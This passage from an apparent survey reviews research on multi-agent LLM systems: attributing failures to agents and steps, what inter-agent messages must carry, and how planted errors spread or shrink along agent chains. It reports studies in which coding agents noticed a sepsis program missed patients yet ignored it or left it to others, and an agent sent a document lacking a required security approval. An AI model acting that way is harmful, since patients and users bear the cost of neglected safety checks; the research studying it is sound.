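A common failure isn't necessarily fatal, either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 failure modes to newer models doing diagnostic investigations, and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect checking best distinguished the two groups. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and with Kimi K2, in 83% and 43%. This link is partly true by definition, because a run that ends with an approved wrong answer almost always contains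 an incorrect check. But systems often recover from an incorrect check, as the successful runs show.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev. Clearer role instructions, including a rule that only the senior agent in a pair could end the conversation, raised the share of test programs that worked from 25% to 34%. In a separate version, the process looped back until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmer had dealt with every review comment, and 41% worked. If the test used 32 programs, as the percentages suggest, this second version produced five more working programs than the original.

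### Tracing a failure to its cause

To repair a system, a developer needs to find out which agent went wrong and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this problem a definition. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that step with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow correctly from the change. If Z goes from 1 to 0, the mistake was decisive. When a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause:

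```
(i*, t*) = the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which
           Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0
```

Three experts applied this definition to 184 failed runs by reading the logs, without rerunning the corrected versions. They needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The resulting benchmark is called Who&When.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of using a model to find the mistake in a log. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step.

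Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what agents wrote but not what they had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to trace reliably. If worker 50 leaves out the keys to the mill, a developer can't tell from such logs whether the worker overlooked the name Marta or never received it. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete records. A model that could search these records named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%.

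The two benchmarks can also attribute the same failure to different agents. Suppose a worker invents a figure and a checker approves it. Under the first definition, the worker is at fault, because its mistake is the earliest one whose correction would save the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker approved the figure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as legitimate, since they may assume different correct ways of doing the task. If so, no method can score 100% against a single official answer.

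Who&When Pro avoids the dispute because the cause of each failure is known. The benchmark's creators took many successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark.

*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares recent methods on all of these benchmarks. The table gives the best result in each column, and results in different columns often come from different methods.

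| Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, system designed by people | 68% | 29% |
| Who&When, systems generated by a program | 68% | 48% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |
| Who&When Pro | 69% | 72% |

Methods have improved since 2025, but they still miss the faulty step in most natural failures. Planted errors are much easier to locate. Qwen3.8-Max found the right step for 72% of them, but for only 11% to 12% of the failures in Who&When. This may be because a planted error stands out from the successful run around it, while a natural one usually develops from earlier steps. The high step score is odd because the agent score is lower, and finding the right step should reveal which agent acted in it.

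The comparison includes no 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best current models might do better. Four of the eight figures in the table come from Su and colleagues' own system, which consists of a small model (9 billion parameters) trained for this task and the software around it. A developer can therefore get a reasonable first guess at which agent caused a failure at low cost, but still has to read the log to find the step where it happened.

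### When checking is nobody's job

Some failures can't be traced to a single agent because every agent did its part correctly. Social psychologists describe a related effect in people, diffusion of responsibility, in which a bystander is less likely to help when others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in agents.

In one task, Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had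 to sacrifice one goal, and the researchers measured what share of sepsis cases the program caught.

One experiment compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared a folder of files but couldn't send each other messages. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

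Stronger models don't always have larger gaps. Another task was to build a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of the single agent or from the team's behavior on a different task.

To find out why the sepsis teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Coders who noticed the harm often ignored it, explained it away, or left it to another agent. This can look like obedience, since a coder told to write one module hasn't been asked to change another agent's.

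A regression estimated how much of the gap these behaviors explain. Across the five models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team. Controlling for whether any agent tested the program reduced the gap to 18 points. Also controlling for whether an agent noticed the harm reduced it to 17, and adding whether one tried to fix it reduced it to 4. Together, the three behaviors account for 84% of the gap, and most of that comes from whether an agent tried to fix the problem.

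The labeling model received each run's final score in advance, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

The remedies are a more direct test, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the result. The most effective single change made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any file. The share of sepsis cases caught rose 26 points on average, slightly more than the gap, though the change worked unevenly on two of the five models. Having the project manager write a safety document for everyone before dividing the work added 15 points. The document did not make agents test more, so it probably led the coders to make more cautious choices within their own modules. The two measures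 together added 32 points and were the most reliable combination in both tasks. They clearly failed to close the gap only with Opus 4.6 on the news recommender, where 8 points remained.

Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the project manager. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. Reviews also failed to close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the whole system. Cognition had a good experience with reviewers, but its reviewer searches for bugs in a set of changes, and a sepsis program that treats too few patients can be free of bugs.

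All the teams ran on Claude models, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, so the size of these effects may differ in ordinary software. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. Adding an agent with authority over ethics, outside the normal chain of command, raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

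## What a message between agents must contain

A team of agents can have every fact it needs and still fail because the facts don't reach the agent that has to use them. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, cite HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the relevant facts among several agents. Across 15 models, these groups answered 30% of questions correctly, compared with 81% for a single agent that had all the facts. Chu and Shen consider three possible causes: the message format may be unable to carry what the decision requires, the sender may leave it out, or the receiver may misuse it.

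### Formats that can't carry the answer

Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely. If a manager asks each agent for the probability that the delivery matches the order, each can only answer 50%, whichever type it has seen, so the manager learns nothing. If the agents send the connector types instead, the manager can tell for certain whether they match.

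Chu and Shen measure this loss with mutual information. Let Y be the outcome (match or no match), U the agents' private evidence, S the information they all share, and P* the probabilities they would report if they made no mistakes. The reporting loss is

```
I(Y; U | S, P*) = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U)
```

Here H(Y | ...) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after learning whatever follows the bar. The loss is therefore the uncertainty that the original evidence would remove but the probabilities don't. In the connector example, the loss is one bit (0.69 nats), which is all the initial uncertainty about the outcome. Better models can't reduce the loss, because its definition already assumes perfect estimates.

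Probabilities are sometimes enough. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection report on a machine. If the errors are independent, a manager can recover the full answer from the agents' odds that the machine is faulty:

```
joint odds = (O_1 × O_2 × O_3) / O_S²
```

O_S is the odds from the inspection alone. If the inspection is right 75% of the time and indicates a fault, O_S is 3. If two sensors also indicate a fault and the third doesn't, the agents' odds are 7, 7 and 9/7. Their product is 63, and dividing by 9 gives 7, a probability of 87.5%. Without the division, the manager would count the inspection three times and arrive at 98.4%.

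Chu and Shen tested a harder version of the connector problem, in which the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. Pooling probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of three small open models. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well, since 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible. When a program forwarded the specifications to a final agent, the agent got all 60 right. In a separate task with nine settings, the penalty measured for Qwen3.5-27B when agents sent probabilities stayed within 0.02 nats of the calculated loss. The 9-billion-parameter version deviated more because it misjudged probabilities and misread facts.

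Verdicts in words can fail in the same way, as when worker 50 correctly reports that its chunk mentions no doctor's daughter.

### Deciding what to send

A sender may also not know what the receiver needs. Suppose one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of K error codes, and another knows which code a machine is showing. If only the agent with the manual may send a message, it must send on the order of K bits to answer reliably, for the same reason as in Liang and colleagues' proof about a list of random bits. If the other agent asks first, the question takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one. With 1,024 codes, the exchange takes 11 bits instead of roughly a thousand. These bounds come from communication complexity, the study of how much separate parties must exchange to compute something together.

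Chu and Shen tested teams of two agents on 100 manuals of 16 or 64 entries and allowed 64 tokens of delivered messages. Only one agent knew the code for the requested entry. When that agent asked first, the team answered all 100 questions correctly with either Qwen model. When a program that didn't know the code sent as many entries as would fit, the team answered 74 correctly. The requested entry was among those sent in only 29 cases, so the other correct answers were guesses. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100.

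Much of the advantage of asking came from the manual's wasteful format. Each entry was written as a labeled item such as "E017=1", so a complete 64-entry manual needed 460 tokens. Chu and Shen then wrote the entries in a fixed order as hexadecimal digits, with each digit covering four entries. The whole manual and the code together took at most 33 tokens, and the final agent answered all 50 sampled questions correctly without any agent asking first.

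Asking also takes more computation and can fail. With Qwen3.5-27B, asking cut the delivered tokens from 61 to 28 per question but raised the total tokens processed from about 4,700 to 12,200, because it required three model calls instead of one. With the small model Gemma-4-E4B, the agent that knew the code failed to send it in 32 of 50 exchanges, and the team answered 35 questions correctly, compared with 37 without asking.

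*AppSci-Bench* (2026) documents poor selection in software work. An orchestrator describes each job to a coding agent in free text, which is all the coding agent sees of the conversation. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. Most of these builds were for compliance reviews, where they averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. A single agent avoids the problem because it reads the file that lists the fields and writes the code itself.

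### Using what arrives

When Chu and Shen enlarged the manual to 1,024 entries, the hexadecimal version still fitted into about 250 tokens. The final agent received all of it, along with the code, but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly when it had up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning. With 32,768 tokens and the same prompts, it answered all 25. Three errors are few, but the agent's success with more reasoning shows that the message already contained the information it needed.

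Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had one model continue another's unfinished work. In one task, the first agent had already updated a customer's address, and only a report remained. The handoff message recorded the update, but Qwen 3.5 Plus repeated it and never submitted the report. Such repetition was rare, occurring in two of 114 attempts where the record was explicit. Models had trouble much more often with working out the current state of a task. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 58% of tasks when given the full history, and in 85% when given the correct state directly.

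An agent can fail to follow a rule even when the message it receives mentions that rule. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) distinguishes information that is still available to the next agent from information that still guides its actions. For example, the next agent may have in its context the fact that a document lacks a required security approval, and send the document anyway. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) covers a related failure by the sender, whose summary keeps the facts but drops the limits on their use.

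### How much communication a task needs

The manual requires one exchange, but other tasks require many. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, proved bounds for three kinds of task. They divide an input of N tokens equally among w agents and limit each message to one or a few tokens. In their simplified language model, each attention head picks out a single position in the text. The table gives the number of steps that must happen one after another and the number of messages, ignoring constant factors.

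| Task | Steps in sequence | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: find one stated fact | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking: follow a series of changes | N/w + log w | w |
| k-hop question: connect k facts | k | k |

In recall, every worker searches its own chunk, and the one that finds the fact reports it. Splitting the input lets the team handle a longer text but doesn't reduce the number of steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove in general that if a team needs only a fixed number of messages, however long the input is, a single agent could do the task in a fixed number of steps. So a team can save steps on longer inputs only by sending more messages.

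State tracking gets faster with more agents if each agent reports where every possible starting state leads. Take the cup game with three positions. A worker's chunk swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in 2 and 3. The worker doesn't know where the ball was when its chunk began, so it can't say where the ball is now, but it can report where each starting position leads: 1 to 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2. If the next chunk swaps positions 1 and 3, an agent with both reports can combine them into 1 to 1, 2 to 3, and 3 to 2. The combined report would be useless if a worker had guessed the ball's position instead. With 64 workers, merging reports in pairs takes six rounds.

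For multi-hop questions, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyze a method like PARSER's, in which one agent sends all the workers a new question for each fact. The problem about Marta takes two questions and two replies, whether there are two workers or 64, and a five-hop problem would take five of each. No method can do much better when the facts are spread among different agents. Adding workers does increase the total work, because every worker has to search its chunk again for each hop.

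Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B against a majority vote among agents that each had the whole input. On recall, a chain's accuracy held steady as the text grew, while the vote's declined. On state tracking, where the task was to say whether a string of digits contained an even number of 1s, pairwise merging did best, especially on long strings. On multi-hop questions, asking for one fact at a time generally beat the vote, and its lead grew with the number of hops. At four hops, the smallest number tested, the vote sometimes won, perhaps because every extra round is another chance for an error.

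If agents can communicate only with their neighbors, the number of rounds needed for everyone to agree on something grows with the network's diameter, because information has to cross the whole network. The diameter is the largest number of links between any two agents. A chain of 64 workers has a diameter of 63, while in a tree with the same number of workers that merges eight reports at a time, no two workers are more than four links apart.

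*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in networks of 4 to 16 agents. With several models, the agents agreed on a common value almost every time. But when each agent had to choose a different group from its neighbors, the best model succeeded in only 62% of cases, although this task takes fewer rounds in theory. Copies of one model may agree easily because they tend to make the same choice anyway, which would also make it harder for them to choose differently.

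### Summaries and structured records

Designers usually let agents write free prose, but they can also require a record with fixed headings. On 739 invented tasks, Li, Maeda and colleagues compared a structured record with a prose summary and an excerpt from the end of the transcript, each with the same number of tokens. The record listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. GPT-4.1 prepared the messages and GPT-5.4 took over the work.

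| What the receiver got | Requirements met, on average | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured record | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full transcript | 94.5% | 57.9% |

Some of the record's lead over prose comes from the setup. The length limit cut off 284 of the prose summaries, and the model that prepared the records for one type of task also received the names of the fields to fill in. Excluding the affected tasks reduces the lead in average score from 5.4 points to 3.0. The record's lead over an excerpt from the end of the transcript is less robust. With all six models tested, the record increased the share of tasks in which the receiver met every requirement, by 7 to 12 points. But when Li, Maeda and colleagues also checked how the receiver reported an order's status, the record did worse than the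 excerpt with every model except GPT-5.4.

Structured messages may also need better prompts. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) compared free text, labeled fields and a fixed JSON format on multi-hop questions and programming problems. With standard prompts, the average scores were 21.1 for free text, 18.6 for labeled fields and 17.9 for JSON. After one automatic method tuned the prompts, the scores were 22.8, 21.0 and 22.1, in the same order. After another, they were 21.3, 23.4 and 24.1. JSON scored highest only with prompts tuned by the second method.

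The evidence that structure saves tokens is stronger. *LDP* (2026) describes a message format with separate fields for the type of task, the instruction and the expected output. The format used 765 tokens, 37% fewer than the 1,215 used by plain text, with no measurable loss of quality. Wrapping the same prose in JSON saved only 7%. In another test, telling the merging agent how confident each worker was did not improve its decisions, even when the confidence labels were accurate.

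What the writer can see probably matters more than the message's layout. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had models play 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents played once each, each passing the next a note of at most 300 characters. That length was enough, because the designer's notes stated all the rules within the limit and let even the weakest model win nearly every time. But all six models did worse as a chain than as a single agent. For four of them, including the two strongest, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt.

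Liu then changed one thing at a time in the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most. The table gives its average score out of five in the last four attempts.

| What the writer sees | What the next agent gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Previous note and one attempt | 300-character note | 1.65 |
| Previous note and one attempt | 1,500-character note | 3.83 |
| Record of every attempt | 300-character note | 3.47 |
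| No note written | Record of every attempt | 4.29 |

The single agent with full memory scored 4.24, so handing the work to a new agent did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. A rule may become clear only after several attempts, and until then the writer can't tell which observations to keep. Instructions did not solve this, and the 300-character note scored 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open.

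Rewriting the notes from the record recovered 70% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss in these games and 82% of GPT-6 Astra's loss in its own ten worst games, but only 40% of the loss for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is smaller in ordinary cases. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.77 with ordinary notes, 4.16 with notes written from the record, and 4.41 as a single agent.

### Pointers and full transcripts

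A sender can also tell the receiver where to find the evidence. Programmers distinguish between passing a copy of data and passing a reference to it, and *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A copy uses more tokens as the data grows, while a reference is only a few digits long and lets the receiver open just the parts it needs once it knows the question. This makes passing a reference similar to asking first.

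*Token Coherence* (2026) counts the tokens that can be saved by sending agents a short reference to a document instead of its full text. If five agents work for 20 steps each and every prompt includes an 8,000-token document, the agents receive 800,000 tokens from that document. If each agent opens the document only at the one step where it needs it, they receive 40,000, plus the short references.

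Li, Maeda and colleagues also measured the benefit of passing on file locations. A model had to name the lines of code relevant to a software bug report, given either a structured record of another agent's first ten steps or an excerpt from the end of the transcript. The record kept 93% of the relevant file paths the first agent had encountered, while the excerpt kept 13%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.23 with the record and 0.08 with the excerpt, on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct lines. The gain was largest when the first agent had seen the file early on, so that its path no longer appeared in the excerpt.

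A full transcript gave the best results in both Liu's games and the 739 takeover tasks, but not in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which examines a switch from a cheaper model to a more expensive one partway through a task. There, keeping the entire transcript, with a notice that another model had written it, gave worse results and cost more than either compressing the transcript first or dropping it. Dropping it may have done little harm because the first model's changes were still in the files, where the second model could inspect them.

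*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) corrects for length when it compares a summary with the full workspace, because long inputs alone can lower performance. If an agent succeeds equally often with either, the summary may still have lost useful information, but its shorter length made up for the loss.

### Raw messages from several steps back

In an ordinary chain, agent 5 receives only agent 4's message. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, also give it the original message from agent 3. They call this Multi-Order Communication, and it works in any network where messages don't travel in circles:

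1. A program collects the messages of all agents up to K steps back and puts the most distant ones first.
2. If there are too many, it finds pairs of messages with similar meanings.
3. A small model writes five merged versions of each pair, each less than half the pair's combined length, and the program keeps the version closest in meaning to the originals.

With seven agents on Gemma 2 27B, the average score over six benchmarks rose by 0.9% to 2.3%, depending on how many links the network had. The largest gain, from 77.3 to 79.1, came in the network with the fewest links, where each agent would otherwise have received the fewest messages. Looking two steps back was the most reliable. Adding a third step raised the score in one network but lowered it in a denser one.

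The extra messages don't always increase the token count. With 20 agents, the usual method used 1.34 million input tokens, while the new one used 1.37 million without merging and 1.25 million with it. But merging took about 80 seconds for a single question with seven agents. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the new method used 23% more input tokens on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and raised accuracy from 92.3% to 92.6%, which is one more correct answer if the test had 285 questions, as the scores suggest.

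These benchmarks don't test the method where it should help most, because every agent received the full question and could often solve the problem without the others' messages. In the novel, a copy of worker 49's message would give worker 51 any fact in it that worker 50 had dropped. But with K set to 2, the original message about Marta's kinship would reach only workers 8 and 9, not worker 50.

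## How an error travels from agent to agent

Agents can spoil an answer by dropping true facts or by passing on false claims. Later agents can calculate with a false claim, explain it and draw conclusions from it, so the result may look more convincing than the original mistake. But each handoff also gives another agent a chance to notice the mistake. In experiments, errors have both survived and shrunk along a chain.

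### A wrong cost in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give the example of a report on Boeing's cost of goods sold, which is the direct cost of making what a company sells. The true figure is $63.1 billion. Four agents work in a chain:

1. The researcher, which should copy figures from the company's filing, writes $71.2 billion.
2. The analyst sees only the researcher's text and calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year.
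3. The writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions.
4. The reviewer has no source documents and can only check whether the report agrees with itself. It does, so the reviewer approves it.

An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If the $65.7 billion was right, costs fell by 4%, and the writer has explained an increase that never happened. Correcting only the $71.2 billion at this point would leave the false growth rate and its explanation in the report.

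To measure how often errors survive, Singh and Pawar used 140 questions about company filings from FinanceBench, a dataset with known answers. They planted 346 errors in the researcher agent's output, two or three per question. A program changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and shifted percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

GPT-4o and a program then checked each agent's output. GPT-4o acted as a judge and had to flag suspicious claims without seeing any source. The program compared the numbers with the known answers, the evidence and the researcher's original text.

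| Output checked | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by number matching | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as raw numbers turn into calculations and then into prose. But these figures don't separate errors that went unnoticed from errors that were no longer in the text, because agents drop false numbers as well as true ones. In a later experiment with the same planted errors and a different model, 96.8% of the false numbers appeared in the researcher's text, but only 60.7% appeared in the final report, even without any checks. If numbers disappeared at the same rate in the first experiment, GPT-4o flagged about 74% of the errors in the researcher's text and 84% of those left in the final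 report, so the surviving errors were no harder to detect. This estimate is rough, since a false growth rate can stay in the text after the number it was calculated from has been dropped.

A judge without sources has to rely on what seems plausible. When Singh and Pawar tested other models on the researcher's text, Llama 3 70B caught 51% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87%. All of them caught false percentages more often than false dollar amounts. A profit margin that jumps by ten points looks odd, but a cost figure for a large company can be 15% too high and still look plausible.

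### Checks between agents

A verification gate is a check on a message before the next agent uses it. Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs. Each gate was a program that compared numbers with known correct values and allowed a difference of up to 2%. It marked wrong numbers and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct ones. The gates made no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds in total.

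| | No checks | One check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, their late check could only flag errors, not correct them. It couldn't reduce the number of errors in the report, so its 2.3-point advantage over no checks must be due to chance. The experiment therefore compares early checks with corrections to a late check without them. A fairer comparison would let the late check send the report back for revision.

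A late check can work well if it leads to corrections. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim in an answer and corrects those that fail. An audit found 284 hallucinations in the initial answers. After correction, 32 answers, or 1.7%, still contained a genuine error. A financial report may be harder to repair this way, because several calculations and explanations can depend on one wrong number.

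*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also shows the importance of correction. It tests a checker that splits each message into separate claims. If a claim contradicts something already confirmed, the checker blocks the message and returns it to its writer. The strictest version also looks up every claim it can't settle. When false claims were planted, this version kept the final result free of the error in 94% of runs. When Xie and colleagues removed the power to block or return messages, the figure was 3%, about the same as with no checker (2%). A faster version, which passed on unsettled claims with a warning, reached 89% and used about a third as many tokens per successful run as the strictest.

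The gates in the financial pipeline had access to the right answers, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. A real pipeline would have to compare each number with the filing or ask a model to do so, and a model makes more mistakes. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts results from clinical trials. A model reads the cited pages, forms its own answer and compares it with the extracted value. When the system dropped every value that the model disagreed with, it removed only about 2% of all values, but 53% of those were correct. Treating the disagreement as advice to another agent worked better. It corrected 0.38% of values instead of 0.26%, and in both cases 0.34% were made wrong.

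The gates also seemed to lower the quality of the financial reports, which scored 3.93, compared with 4.44 with the check at the end. Singh and Pawar attribute most of this drop to 87 cases, about a third of those caught, in which the wrong number disappeared but the next agent didn't use the correct one, leaving a gap. The score measures only whether a report is consistent with itself, so a report based on a false cost can score well. The score is also noisy, since reports with the check at the end scored 0.28 higher than those with no checks, even though that check changed nothing in them. Reports with the gates scored only 0.23 lower than those with no checks.

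### The escape probabilities

Singh and Pawar model an error as passing through four states: a raw fact, a derived figure, a claim in a narrative, and finally an invisible error. At each handoff, the error escapes with a probability equal to the share of errors that the gate missed. Multiplying these gives the predicted chance of survival:

```
P(survival) = s_1 × s_2 × s_3 = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106
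```

The model therefore predicts that 10.6% of errors will survive all three gates, while the experiment found 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and changes of units, which can prevent the program from recognizing a number.

A larger problem is that the formula assumes each gate catches its usual share of the errors that earlier gates missed. The gate after the researcher flagged 261 errors (75.4%), and all three gates together flagged 266 (76.9%). The two later gates therefore caught only five of the 85 errors that the first missed, whereas the formula predicts about 48. Nearly all the errors they flagged were ones that the first gate had already flagged and a later agent had repeated anyway. If a program can't match a number at one gate, perhaps because "71200" has lost its unit, it will probably miss it at the next gate too.

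The escape probability of 89.3% at the last gate also exaggerates how well prose hides errors. The percentages appear to be shares of all 346 errors, but only 24.6% of the false numbers were still in the text when it reached that gate. The gate flagged 10.7% of the total, or about 43% of those that remained. The same calculation gives detection rates of 78% for the gate after the researcher and 74% for the one after the analyst. Prose makes numbers harder to match, but the effect is much smaller than in the model.

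Singh and Pawar advise developers to put the first gate directly after the researcher, and they consider it more valuable than the other two combined. This is true for detecting errors but perhaps not for correcting them. After the first gate, 70% of the false numbers still appeared in the analyst's text, compared with 92% in the pipeline without checks, though some analysts may have quoted a false number next to its correction. After the second gate, 25% appeared in the writer's text, compared with 66% without checks. The second gate found almost nothing new, but repeating the warning seems to have helped.

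### A chain in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that answers contained fewer unsupported claims after passing through more agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into separate claims and combined a comparison with reference facts and a model's judgment into a score from 0 (no hallucination) to 1 (the worst possible).

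Along the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall if agents remove some true claims along with doubtful ones. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected the claim in 35% of cases and made a false claim less wrong in another 19%. They left false claims unchanged in 21% of cases and made them worse in 7%. They deleted claims in 11% of cases and spoiled or needlessly removed true ones in another 4%.

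Some of the improvement came from the choice of models. The third agent's average score matches Llama 3 70B's to six decimal places, and the first agent's matches GPT-5.3's just as exactly, so evidently GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and Llama always went third. Llama may simply write answers that score better.

A separate test ran the three models in all six possible orders. The final score, where lower is better, was lowest with Llama last (0.263 and 0.271) and highest with GPT-5.3 last (0.326 and 0.338). But GPT-5.3 still did better at the end of a chain than at the start, where it averaged 0.418, so the chain itself seems to account for a little over half of the improvement in the main runs.

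### Why the two results differ

The results conflict less than they appear to. Even without gates, the number of planted errors in the financial pipeline fell by 37% between the researcher's text and the final report. The hallucination score in the other experiment fell by 36%. These measure different things, so the close match is a coincidence. Both chains clearly lost many errors on the way, though Singh and Pawar emphasize those that survived.

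The experiments also differed in three ways. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original prompt and all earlier outputs, while the financial analyst saw only the researcher's text. Their topics were covered in the models' training, so a later agent could recognize a false statement about DNA, but it would be much less likely to know Boeing's costs in a particular year. In their main runs, the models made the errors themselves. A model may doubt a claim that another model invented, but a planted number looks like any other number in the text. Jamshidi and colleagues also list runs with planted errors in their design, but don't report separate results for them.

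Access to earlier messages doesn't seem to be enough to stop an error from spreading. Xie and colleagues gave the first agent in a chain a false but plausible notice that a data source had moved. Later agents could read the earlier outputs, but nearly all adopted the claim. More messages help only if one of them contradicts the error.

Access to the original case seems to help more. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) had five agents make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. Every agent saw the person's details. The researchers replaced one agent's answer with a biased one, always yes for men and no for women, and counted how many later decisions changed. In chains, the effect usually faded with distance. With Gemma 4 26B, 30% of the final agent's decisions changed when the biased answer came directly before it.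 When the biased answer came first in the chain, an average of 17% of later decisions changed. Gemma mostly moved away from the biased answer, so these figures measure disruption more than the spread of bias. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt the biased answer.

Chataigner and colleagues found some evidence that rewording makes errors harder to resist. They sent the last agent's answer back to the first, which then made the final decision. With Qwen3-8B, 14% of final decisions changed when the biased answer came directly from the previous agent, compared with 28% when another agent had read and responded to it first. They suggest that openly biased reasoning is easier to recognize than a paraphrase of it.

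In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent designs on HotpotQA. When they planted a false fact in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. When they gave the false fact to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Agents with a clean copy of the input could apparently compensate for the error, but some of the difference may be because the shared error reached more agents.

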